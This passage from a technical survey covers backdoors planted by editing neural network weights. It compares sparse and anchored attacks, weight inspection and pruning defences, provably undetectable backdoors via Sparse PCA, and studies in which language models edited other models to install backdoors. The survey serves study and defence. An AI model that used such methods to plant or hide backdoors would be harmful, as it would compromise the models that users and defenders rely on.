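| 12 × 12 | 91.43 | 98.61 | 1.5 |
| 14 × 14 | 92.00 | 99.82 | 0.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 92.15 | 99.99 | 0.1 |

With the largest trigger, which covers a quarter of the image, most of the attacks flipped no bits. The pattern alone fooled the unaltered network, so these attacks changed only the input. With a small trigger, the attack depended on changing the weights, and clean accuracy fell to 52%. *Neural Network Surgery* used a fixed five-pixel pattern, so its three changed weights are not directly comparable to Bai and colleagues' four flipped bits.

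Two defences raised the number of flips the single-image attack needed, but the attack still succeeded every time. Doubling the network's width raised the number from 5.6 to 8.8 on CIFAR-10. Piece-wise clustering, a training method that discourages weights close to zero, raised it to 18.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 51.1 on ImageNet. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy before any attack from 69.50% to 63.62%.

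### Which limit best preserves ordinary behaviour

The best evidence favours limiting output drift, known as anchoring, at least for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested sparse surgery, a size penalty and anchoring on the same network with the same 640 images. Sparse surgery and anchoring had almost equal attack success, but anchoring changed about 15 answers per thousand, compared with 27 for sparse surgery. Theory also supports anchoring. To second order, the rise in clean loss is ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how strongly that loss responds to each combination of weight changes δ. The L0 count and the L2 size ignore H, whereas anchoring measures the response directly.

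The sparse method in that comparison may have been weak, however. Zhang and colleagues list its setting as a value of λ, which suggests the L1 penalty, the least successful of the methods in *Neural Network Surgery*. They also don't report how many weights it changed in these runs. The dynamic pruning method reached a correlation of 0.829 with 100 changed weights and 97.97% success. Anchoring with the full training set reached a correlation of 0.822 and 99.32% success. These figures are too close to rank the two methods, and they come from different networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34.

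Attack success also varies within the tables. The L2 penalty's backdoor worked only 93.48% of the time, so its consistency may look better than it would at a higher success rate. A fair test would adjust every method to the same success rate and then compare side effects, but none of these papers does that. Garg, Zhao and Bai and their colleagues report clean accuracy but not input-by-input consistency, so their attacks can't be compared on that measure. The aims differ too, since relabelling one photograph is a smaller task than installing a backdoor that works on every image.

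The amount of clean data may matter more than the choice of limit. Fault sneaking left the CIFAR-10 network with 18.3% accuracy when the attacker had 50 images and 76.4% with 1,000. On IMDB, anchoring with 64 sentences gave a correlation of 0.470. Ordinary backdoor training in *Neural Network Surgery* gave 0.697 using the full training set and no limit on the changes.

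## Whether inspection of the weights can reveal the change

Sparse surgery and logit anchoring keep a backdoored model's answers close to the original's, but an inspector can also examine the weights. How much this reveals depends mostly on what the inspector can compare the weights with.

### With a trusted hash or the original file

Comparing the weights with a trusted hash or a copy of the original reveals any change, however sparse. But a hash can't show where the change is or what it does, and a harmless conversion to another number format also changes the hash.

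Comparing the weights with the original file also shows which ones changed, and this helps an inspector more when the change is sparse. In the BERT backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, most of the changed weights belonged to the embedding of "cf", so a list of them would practically reveal the trigger. Their three-weight image backdoor would lead an inspector to a single channel. The single-image attack of Bai and colleagues changed only the last-layer weights of two classes, one of which was the attacker's target. A change spread over every weight proves tampering equally well but doesn't direct the inspector to any particular part of the network.

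An inspector who trusts the original model can simply use it, so comparing the delivered weights with the original mainly helps to work out what the attacker wanted. Inspection is harder when the supplier has openly fine-tuned or compressed a public model. The weights then differ from the original for a legitimate reason, and the inspector has to decide whether the difference also contains a backdoor.

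### With only the delivered model

Without a reference copy, an inspector has to judge statistically whether the weights look unusual for a clean model. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes an older approach in which developers trained hundreds of clean and poisoned models, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Such a detector may do poorly on attacks unlike those in its training examples.

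Another approach starts from how a backdoor has to work. A trigger is often a small change to the input that must cause a large change in the output, so some part of the network has to respond to it strongly. Xu and Koffas measured this response in their comparison of 12 attacks. For channel k of a layer, they averaged the following distance over a set of clean images x:

‖f_k(x) − f_k(x + trigger)‖₂,

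where f_k is the channel's output. Even attacks designed to hide the trigger, or its effect on the network's internal features, left channels that responded far more strongly than any in a clean network. When Xu and Koffas removed the channels above a suitable threshold, they disabled all ten of the backdoors they tried this on and kept clean accuracy high.

That measurement requires the trigger, which an inspector wouldn't have. A defence called channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses only the weights. It calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 can turn an input change of length 1 into an output change of at most 5. CLP then removes the channels with unusually high limits. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of nine of the 12 attacks from at least 90% to below 10%. BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as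 its trigger, still had a success rate of 49%, and two other attacks stayed above 97%. CLP repairs a model without determining whether it was attacked, but for those nine attacks the weights alone were enough to identify the right channels.

### How concentration helps a defender

Adversarial neuron pruning is an earlier way to find backdoor neurons without the trigger. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang reasoned that a backdoor neuron barely activates on ordinary images, but that scaling its weights and bias can activate it without the trigger. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's label.

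Their defence multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask between 0 and 1 and chooses the masks m to minimise

αL(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + r).

L is the loss on clean images, and r is the most damaging extra scaling, up to 0.4 in either direction. The formula here omits the attack on the biases. The constant α balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to scaling. The method removes any neuron whose mask ends below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by the paper's count, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. Against a backdoor triggered by a blended pattern, removing 233 neurons cut attack success from 100% to 0.46% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. Attack success fell below 1% for five of six attacks. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer was enough.

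Newer repairs work better than adversarial neuron pruning, which left two of the 12 attacks in Xu and Koffas's comparison with success rates of 49% and 68%. The most effective defence was FT-SAM, which retrains the network with sharpness-aware minimisation and shrinks unusually large neuron weights. On CIFAR-10, it left no attack with a success rate above 24%. It was less reliable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where three of eight earlier attacks still succeeded at least 76% of the time.

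Of the attacks in this comparison, DFBA comes closest to a sparse change. It edits a few parameters directly to create a path of one neuron per layer. Its success rate fell from 100% to below 10% under all four pruning defences, presumably because so few neurons carried the backdoor. However, it stayed at 100% under two of the five fine-tuning defences, so concentrating the backdoor in a few neurons doesn't help every kind of repair.

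A backdoor that changes few weights can still be spread across many neurons, since a hundred changed weights could all feed one neuron or each feed a different one. The three-weight backdoor of Zhang and colleagues makes all its changes on one channel, so it looks vulnerable to neuron pruning. Their 100-weight version is harder to judge, and none of the 12 attacks in this comparison used perturbation pruning.

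### A backdoor spread across the network

Xu and Koffas also built their own attack, Grond, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. With 5% of the training images poisoned, its success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 91.7% after the four pruning defences and 93.4% after the five fine-tuning defences. The best earlier attack averaged 84.5% and 64.2%, respectively. FT-SAM reduced Grond's success only to 80.1%.

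Five detectors also missed most of 60 Grond models. The best flagged 11, and two flagged none. The comparison doesn't include how many clean models each detector flagged, so it measures missed backdoors, not overall accuracy. Even a defender who knew the trigger couldn't remove the channels most responsive to it without lowering accuracy on clean inputs.

The spreading seems to have protected the backdoor. On the newer architecture InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM cut the attack's success to 2.4% when Xu and Koffas left out the component that spreads the backdoor, but only to 92.0% when they included it. A supplier who can rewrite the whole file may therefore hide a backdoor better by changing many weights than by changing few.

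### From untried defences to a proof

Grond's results cover only the defences that Xu and Koffas tried, and a new defence might find the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could escape every efficient inspection method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They gave two constructions that rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

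One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can give any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. A second construction provides that guarantee for models that learn on top of randomly drawn features. The attacker tampers only with the random draw, and the backdoor remains undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data.

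Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that this second construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. They extend the idea to trained image classifiers with many layers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

### The Sparse PCA problem

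The proof relies on a statistical puzzle. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. In the Sparse PCA detection problem, someone receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

- **No hidden direction:** y ~ N(0, I)
- **A hidden direction:** y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The solver has to tell two distributions apart. The first, N(0, I), is pure noise, with variance 1 in every direction. The second has variance 1 + θ along v, a vector of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. The solver doesn't know which entries those are. If v has d = 512 entries and k = 22 of them are non-zero, there are about 10³⁸ possible sets of positions, far too many to check one by one.

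If θ is large, ordinary PCA finds the direction easily. The hardness assumption concerns weak signals, where k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than

k√(log d / t).

The assumption is that, as d grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can then beat guessing by any fixed margin. It is unproved. Its main support is a link to the planted clique conjecture, under which no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

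### From the puzzle to the weights

In a fully connected layer, each output neuron has its own column of d incoming weights. Let w be one of the original columns. Choudhary and colleagues compare two altered versions:

- **Clean reference:** w + η
- **Backdoored:** w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise with variance τ² in every entry. The secret direction s is sparse and shared by all the altered columns in a layer. The coefficient ξ differs between columns and has variance σ². The trigger pushes the layer's input along s, so the extra term has a large effect on triggered images. Ordinary images have little component along s, so ideally the term barely affects them.

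Subtracting w and dividing by τ turns these columns into samples from the Sparse PCA problem, with θ = σ²/τ². An efficient detector that could tell backdoored models from clean references would therefore also solve Sparse PCA, which is infeasible under the assumption. Someone with Sparse PCA samples could multiply them by τ, add them to the columns of a clean model, and run the detector on the result. That result would be exactly a clean reference if the samples were pure noise, and exactly a backdoored model if they had a hidden direction. For several layers, the proof replaces one layer at a time. The detector's advantage at each layer is small, and the sum of these advantages is still small.

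The result covers inspectors who know how the attack works, and even those who know the original weights. The latter could see that someone had changed the weights, but within the range the assumption covers, they couldn't tell whether the change was harmless noise or noise containing a backdoor.

"Sparse" describes the signal in this attack, not the total change to the weights, because the added noise alters every weight in the affected columns. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that is 5,120 weights, whereas a signal with 22 non-zero entries per column would alter at most 220. In the experiments, even the signal was dense in the ordinary weights, because Choudhary and colleagues used a direction that was sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. Without the noise, the changes to the columns would all be multiples of one vector, and anyone with the original file could see the pattern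 immediately. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who changes only a few weights.

### How well the attack worked

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives percentages averaged over ten random seeds. "Trigger alone" is the share of triggered images that the unaltered model put in the target class. The last column gives attack success after 20 passes of fine-tuning on clean images.

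| Dataset and network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success | Trigger alone | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
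| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 | 56.2 |

Attack success exceeded 93% for all three networks on CIFAR-10 but was lower in most of the other tests. On traffic signs it also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of clean accuracy as 1.5 to 8 points, but the individual losses range from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

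They then tried three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten clean ones for comparison, for each combination of dataset and network. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes the model assign images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two. The totals below come from adding up the published rates.

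| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Clean references flagged, of 90 | Mean distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The distinguishing advantage is the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored and reference models. It averaged 0.12, which is no better than chance. With so few models, a detector that flagged each one at random with 30% probability would average about 0.16. UNICORN may be a partial exception, because it flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as reference models, and a gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred.

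All three detectors look for a trigger. Unlike CLP, none of them looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about the kind of inspection the theorem addresses.

### What the tested models give away

The loss of accuracy is itself a clue. The noise alone lowered the accuracy of the clean references by at most about 0.2 points, while most of the backdoored ConvNets and ResNets lost far more. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a test could simply count each model's errors and flag every model with accuracy below 85%. If accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, this test would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the references, an advantage above 0.9.

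To use the rule, an inspector has to know what accuracy to expect, and a dishonest supplier could advertise 78%. The rule also wouldn't help much with the ViT on CIFAR-10, which lost only 0.2 points. But the theorem covers all efficient tests, including measuring accuracy. It describes what happens as layers grow wider without limit, so a result from a single network can't contradict it, but a gap this large suggests that the tested networks are far from that limit.

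The published signal strengths suggest the same. The assumption requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), which is about 17 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten altered columns. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report put θ at 9,200 or more. They argue that θ divided by k doesn't grow systematically with layer width, which is compatible with the theorem's condition in the limit. That may be right for a last layer with a fixed number of classes. But in a hidden layer the number of altered columns grows with k, so θ would have to grow more slowly than k.

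At these strengths, an inspector with the original ResNet-18 would not need a clever algorithm. The signal in a typical column would be at least four times as long as the noise. Subtracting the original weights would leave ten columns of changes, and two typical columns would be nearly parallel or nearly opposite, with a cosine of about 0.95 in size. For noise alone, the typical cosine would be about 0.04. Choudhary and colleagues report no such test against the original weights. (They did recover the secret direction by subtracting the reference's weights, but only to check their own assumptions.)

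The attacker can't simply weaken the signal. For a hidden layer, Choudhary and colleagues prove a bound on the signal passed to the next layer that is, on average, proportional to c₀σ − τ, where c₀ is the lowest rate at which the altered neurons are active on clean images. If that rate is one half, the bound guarantees nothing until σ is more than twice τ. A stronger signal makes the backdoor more reliable, but the hardness assumption requires a weak one. Wider layers allow a larger range of signal strengths that meet both requirements, but the experiments don't include a network that works within that range.

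A smaller gap between the proof and the experiments comes from how the attack assigns coefficients to classes. The proof treats the coefficients as independent draws, but in the experiments the attack gave the largest one to the target class and the most negative ones to its closest competitors. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the difficulty comes from the hidden direction, not the order of the columns. This is plausible, but the reduction as written doesn't cover an order that depends on the coefficients' values.

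### Whether the clean reference is the right comparison

The theorem compares backdoored models with noisy versions of a clean model, but honest suppliers don't normally add Gaussian noise to their last layers. Choudhary and colleagues defend this comparison by defining a clean model by its behaviour. By their definition, a noisy model that gives the same answers as a clean one has no backdoor, so a sound detector should pass it. Any detector that catches their attack must then also flag these harmless models.

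The measurements mostly support the claim that the references are harmless. The references agreed with the original models on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, and the trigger worked at most about a percentage point better on them than on the originals. But "the same answers on every input" is too strong, since the ConvNet reference differed from its original on nearly 3% of CIFAR-10 test images.

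A repository that screens uploads must instead separate backdoored models from the models that honest suppliers send. If it could recognise artificial noise in a last layer, it could reject every model that had it. It would wrongly reject the clean references too, but this would affect hardly any honest suppliers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover the comparison between a backdoored model and an ordinary trained one. Choudhary and colleagues say that a detector's advantage against the references carries over to the original models. That follows for detectors that use only a model's answers, because the references and the originals give nearly the same answers, but it doesn't follow for detectors that read the weights, because the added noise makes those different.

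Attackers might respond by persuading honest suppliers to add noise, or by finding a natural process that leaves similar noise. Until someone tests whether the noise is recognisable, the theorem is better read as a limit on detectors that must never flag a harmless model than as a forecast of what a repository could catch.

### Repairing a model without a verdict

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more effort into repairs that don't depend on finding the backdoor first. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) predates their theorem and has a category for such repairs, "blind backdoor removal", in which defenders treat a model without checking whether it has a backdoor.

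Choudhary and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to repair the networks by fine-tuning the fully connected layers on between 390 and 730 clean images. Attack success fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but it stayed above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor faded. After one pass through the data, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, while the backdoor kept working. Fine-tuning can therefore erase the drop in accuracy that would have made an inspector suspicious. However, they tested only plain fine-tuning, not FT-SAM or the pruning defences that worked better in the comparison by Xu and Koffas.

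Altering a model to make it safer or smaller has its own risks. Egashira and colleagues reported at the ICLR conference in 2026 that a model can behave differently after its user prunes it.

Goldwasser and Shafer (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a repair with a proof behind it that needs no access to the weights. It draws on random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose that the correct label is a linear function f of a string of bits, with addition modulo 2. Then for any random string r,

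f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r).

To label a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and adds the two outputs. Each query looks completely random on its own, so the trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the sum is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r makes the label more reliable. The attacker can no longer trigger the backdoor, although it may still be in the weights.

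Their strongest result guarantees the removal of every backdoor when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few simple patterns of this linear kind can capture. Image classification has no known structure of this sort, so the guarantee probably doesn't extend to the image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues attacked.

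## Whether many different perturbations work equally well

Removing one backdoor or protecting one set of weights helps less if an attacker could get the same effect by changing other weights. Whether that is possible depends on what kind of redundancy the network has.

Suppose a network has three weights, and a backdoor works whenever the changes to the first two, δ₁ and δ₂, add up to at least 1. The perturbation (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) works, but so does (0.6, 0.6, 0), so changing the third weight is unnecessary. The perturbations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) also work, even though they change different weights. Every perturbation close to (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) works too, so there is a region of weight space that is adversarial.

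Now suppose the backdoor works whenever δ₁ is at least 1. The region of working perturbations is still large, and many of them have unnecessary entries, but all of them change the first weight. Protecting that one weight would block every attack, so a large region doesn't imply a choice of supports.

### Regions of weight space

Yu and colleagues argue most explicitly for regions. They call altered weights adversarial parameters if they are close to the originals, leave accuracy almost unchanged and make the network much less robust. They score these weights by an adversarial rate, γ₁(1 − γ₂), which reaches 1 when the network keeps all of its accuracy and none of its robustness. One of their robustness measures is adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network labels correctly under every alteration within a fixed limit. Another estimates the distance from an input to the nearest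 error. It divides the correct class's lead over a rival by the rate at which that lead changes with the input.

They prove that adversarial parameters exist in sufficiently deep networks. The proof covers networks with L hidden ReLU layers of equal width, and each weight may move by at most ε. Let h be the list of signals that enters a layer on an ordinary input, and Q the change to that layer's weight matrix. The proof uses only changes for which

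Qh = 0 for every ordinary input.

The layer's output on ordinary inputs is then exactly what it was, so accuracy can't fall. An altered input produces signals outside this set, and Q does act on those. With suitable changes, each layer adds at least a fixed amount to the output's squared sensitivity to the input. An adversarial rate of at least 1 − ρ is therefore possible if

L > 1 + 4A(1 − ρ) / (ρε²s²),

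where A is an upper limit on the original network's squared sensitivity and s combines several lower limits on how strongly signals pass through the layers.

With A = s = 1 and ρ = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a limit of ε = 1 requires more than 37 layers, and a limit of ε = 0.1 requires more than 3,601. The theorem also requires A and s to stay fixed as layers are added, although sensitivity often grows or shrinks with depth. The single-input version requires every neuron to respond to that input, so it doesn't apply if even one ReLU neuron is switched off. The version for a distribution of inputs relaxes this requirement, but it measures robustness by average sensitivity, so it doesn't prove that a small alteration causes an error.

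Their experiments support the role of depth. When each weight of VGG19, an image classifier, could change by up to 4% of its magnitude, adding 32 layers raised the adversarial rate from 0.32 to 0.53. Making the network 2.5 times as wide instead gave a rate of 0.30.

Many different changes can satisfy the condition Qh = 0. If a layer has 512 inputs but the ordinary signals span only 100 dimensions, each row of Q must satisfy 100 linear equations in 512 unknowns. Any 101 positions in the row are enough for a non-zero solution, so each row has at least five non-overlapping sets of positions where a change can leave ordinary outputs unchanged. This calculation doesn't show which of those changes also destroy robustness, and real signals only approximately lie in a lower-dimensional space.

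### What a ball of adversarial weights establishes

Yu and colleagues also argue that, because a network's outputs change continuously with its weights, a small ball around any adversarial set of weights contains only adversarial weights. They conclude that adversarial parameters are "inevitable in certain sense".

The ball exists, at least when robustness is estimated on a finite sample and no input lies exactly on a decision boundary. But by the same argument, a well-behaved network is also surrounded by a ball of well-behaved networks. The argument also doesn't establish the ball's radius. In a network with ten million weights, a radius of 0.01 allows each weight to change by only about 0.000003 if all of them change equally.

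A ball of working perturbations around a sparse perturbation δ also doesn't provide alternative supports, meaning other small sets of weights that could be changed instead. Suppose δ changes 100 weights by 0.1 each, and every perturbation within 0.05 of δ works. Every perturbation in this ball still changes all 100 weights, because none of those entries can reach zero. Most also change all the other weights slightly, which makes them less sparse.

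Random changes give a better idea of how common adversarial weights are. Yu and colleagues compared random changes with deliberately chosen ones on two CIFAR-10 networks they had trained to be robust. The first column gives the maximum change allowed to each weight, as a percentage of that weight's size.

| Change to the weights | VGG19: clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Adversarial rate | ResNet-56: clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Adversarial rate |
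|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 0 | 83 | 49 | 0 |
| Chosen, up to 2% | 78 | 38 | 0.15 | 84 | 39 | 0.20 |
| Chosen, up to 6% | 76 | 22 | 0.49 | 86 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Chosen, up to 10% | 77 | 8 | 0.79 | 87 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Random, up to 10% | 78 | 34 | 0.24 | 81 | 45.5 | 0.06 |

The attack on ResNet-56 removed nearly all the model's robustness and raised its clean accuracy by four points. Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the attack may have recovered what was lost. A buyer who tested only accuracy would think the altered model was better.

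Random changes of the same permitted size did far less damage, so strongly adversarial weights occupy a small part of the space around the original. Yu and colleagues call them "sparse around the trained parameters", meaning that they are rare, not that few weights change. They seem to be less rare when the attack has a narrower aim. When it only had to ruin accuracy on one class and preserve the others, VGG19's score at the 4% limit was 0.83, though that score uses a slightly different formula.

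### A sparse version with nearly random supports

Yu and colleagues also tested a version that limits the number of changed weights. It picks two entries of a weight matrix at random and swaps them if the swap would lower the attacker's loss to first order. Swapping only rearranges the values in the matrix, so a check on their distribution would not detect the swaps.

On VGG19, swaps in 16 matrices reduced adversarial accuracy from 45% to 22% and clean accuracy from 80% to 74%, for an adversarial rate of 0.47. Unfiltered random swaps in 16 matrices reduced clean accuracy to 57%. On ResNet-56, the result depended on how robustness was measured. Swaps in 20 matrices had an adversarial rate of 0.59 by adversarial accuracy but only 0.03 by estimated distance to an error. Swaps in 30 matrices reduced clean accuracy to 72%, which is 87% of the original. Yu and colleagues required at least 90% for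 a successful attack.

This is indirect evidence that changing different sets of weights can work. If gradients and weight values are unrelated, about half of all random pairs pass the filter, so the selection is close to random. In ResNet-56, the number of pairs the method swapped was 1% of the number of entries in a matrix, so it changed about 2% of the entries. Two independent selections would share only about 2% of their changed weights. However, Yu and colleagues report average results and do not compare the weights changed in different runs.

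### What random subsets imply

The BERT experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a more direct inference. When they let training change only a random million of BERT's 110 million weights, the backdoor worked on every triggered review in both tasks. If all the weights are randomly split into 110 non-overlapping groups of a million, each group is itself a random million. If a random million works with probability p, the expected number of working groups is 110p, even if the groups' successes are not independent. With p close to 1, about 110 non-overlapping sets of weights should each be enough for a working backdoor.

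The least certain part of this estimate is p, the chance that a random selection of weights works. Zhang and colleagues compared three runs per setting in their CIFAR-10 significance tests. If the BERT results also come from three runs, each with a new random selection, three successes rule out only values of p below about 0.37 at 95% confidence. Even if p were 0.37, about 40 groups would work. But if the runs reused one selection, they show only that one set of weights works.

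The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10, where changing a random 10,000 of 11 million weights produced a backdoor with 96% success but lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points. That suggests about 1,100 non-overlapping sets of weights could each hold a backdoor. Choosing the weights more carefully avoided most of the accuracy loss, so these sets would not all work equally well.

The attack failed on both tasks when it could change only a random 100,000 of BERT's weights. This may be partly because a smaller random group contains less of the gradient. On average, a random million weights contain 1/110 of the gradient's squared norm, so a perturbation confined to them must be about 10 times as long to have the same first-order effect as one that can use every weight. For a random 100,000, the factor is about 33.

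A more specific explanation may be that a small random group of weights often lacks the most useful ones. BERT's embedding of the trigger word "cf" has 768 weights, which the model uses only when the text contains that word. A random million of BERT's weights includes about seven of these on average and almost never misses them all. A random 100,000 includes 0.7 on average and misses them all about half the time. Other weights can also respond to the word, so this may not be the whole explanation.

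It also makes the 110 supports look less independent. They would share no weights, but many might work by changing the same word's embedding. A defender who learned the trigger could replace that embedding, which might disable many supports at once.

Much sparser supports probably overlap. More than half of the 1,000 weights that dynamic surgery selected in BERT belonged to the "cf" embedding, which has 768 weights. If two runs each selected more than 500 of those 768, they would share more than 230. Two random selections of 1,000 weights from 110 million would share about 0.009 weights on average. An attacker who can change a million weights may therefore have a very wide choice of supports, but the choice may be quite narrow near the minimum number of changes.

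### Neurons that can stand in for one another

Some of this freedom comes from the network's structure. Neurons in the same fully connected layer receive the same inputs and send their outputs to the same places, so an attacker can replace any unneeded neuron in the layer with the same effect.

In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) removed each of the 128 neurons in one layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, one at a time, and counted how many of the network's answers changed on 1,000 validation images. For 85 of the neurons, no answer changed. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers, and usually fewer than 1%.

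Their attack makes the network give a chosen answer to one trigger input, while its outputs on a validation set that the attacker hasn't seen stay the same. A single neuron does this by computing

D · ReLU(⟨x, w⟩ − b),

where x is the list of signals entering the layer. The weights w point in the direction of the trigger's signals, and the bias b keeps the neuron at zero unless an input goes far enough in that direction. The constant D sets the strength of its effect on the output.

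When Tyukin and colleagues added a neuron, the attack succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on CIFAR-10 and all 20 on MNIST. When they replaced an existing neuron, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on MNIST. They always replaced the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights, so they didn't test replacing other neurons.

The layer's symmetry fills part of that gap. Suppose an added neuron stays at zero on every validation image. Replacing any one of the 85 unneeded neurons with it would leave every validation answer unchanged, because neither the removal nor the new neuron affects them. If the new neuron's effect on the trigger is strong enough, the attack should work in all 85 positions. Each position uses different weights, so the same attack could be made by changing any of 85 non-overlapping sets of weights. The network may still not tolerate losing all 85 neurons at once, because some may compensate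 for the loss of others.

Tyukin and colleagues trained 100 MNIST networks at each of five layer widths and removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights. Removing these neurons was less likely to change a network's answers when the layer was wider. In layers of 400 neurons, removing such a neuron left every validation answer unchanged in more than 90% of cases, compared with just over 60% in layers of ten.

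The incoming weights can vary too. The attack chooses a direction at random and then searches for a trigger input whose signals point that way. If it finds an exact match, the probability that any of M validation inputs sets off the neuron is at most

[M / (2q√π)] · [Γ(n/2) / Γ((n + 1)/2)] · (1 − q²)^((n−1)/2).

Here n is the number of signals, Γ is the gamma function (a continuous version of the factorial), and q is how far an input must go in the trigger's direction before it can set off the neuron, as a fraction of the radius that contains the validation data. With n = 200, M = 2,500 and q = 0.3, this limit is about 2%, so at least 98% of random directions would work. Each direction has its own trigger, though, so the result shows that many attacks are possible, but not that one trigger can be made to work in many ways.

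The formula can also greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed. On average, only about nine of the 128 signals in the CIFAR-10 network were non-zero. With so few dimensions and the settings used there, the bound guarantees nothing, yet 13 of the 20 attacks worked.

### Different editors, same model

Two studies from November 2026 compared edits that language models made directly to other networks' weights. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash a written description of a backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews. Over 18 sessions, it edited three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. The backdoors worked on an average of 99.2% of targeted reviews from the collection used for editing, and on 97.6% from a different collection.

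In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on the final block of layers. The remaining session succeeded with a middle block of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so other locations can work. However, that edit needed a relative change of 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% in the other sessions on that model. It also reduced the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 6.25 points, the largest drop in the study. All 18 sessions used the same editor, so the preference for the final block may partly reflect the editor's habits.

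Seventeen edits changed nearly every entry of one weight matrix. The remaining one rewrote a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B, changing 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights. It worked on 99.8% of targeted reviews from one collection and all of those from the other, and did not change the model's answers on clean reviews. The editor also made dense edits to Llama-3.2-1B, so changing very different sets of weights produced the same backdoor behaviour in one model. These sets may still overlap, because about a third of the neuron's weights probably lie in the matrix that the dense edits changed.

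The number of changed weights also overstates how complex the dense edits are. Some were rank-one changes, in which each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Such a change can alter 22 million weights using about 13,000 independent numbers. Comparing which weights were changed is uninformative for dense edits, because two edits that change every entry of a matrix overlap completely even if their directions are unrelated. Liu and colleagues don't report how similar their edits were by either measure.

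In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the same starting networks and the same instructions. The language models couldn't run the networks or access any task data. The starting accuracies were 94.99% for the small MNIST network, 91.96% for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 94.79% for a Qwen model that classified news articles.

| Editor | MNIST: weights changed | ResNet-18: attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Qwen: attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
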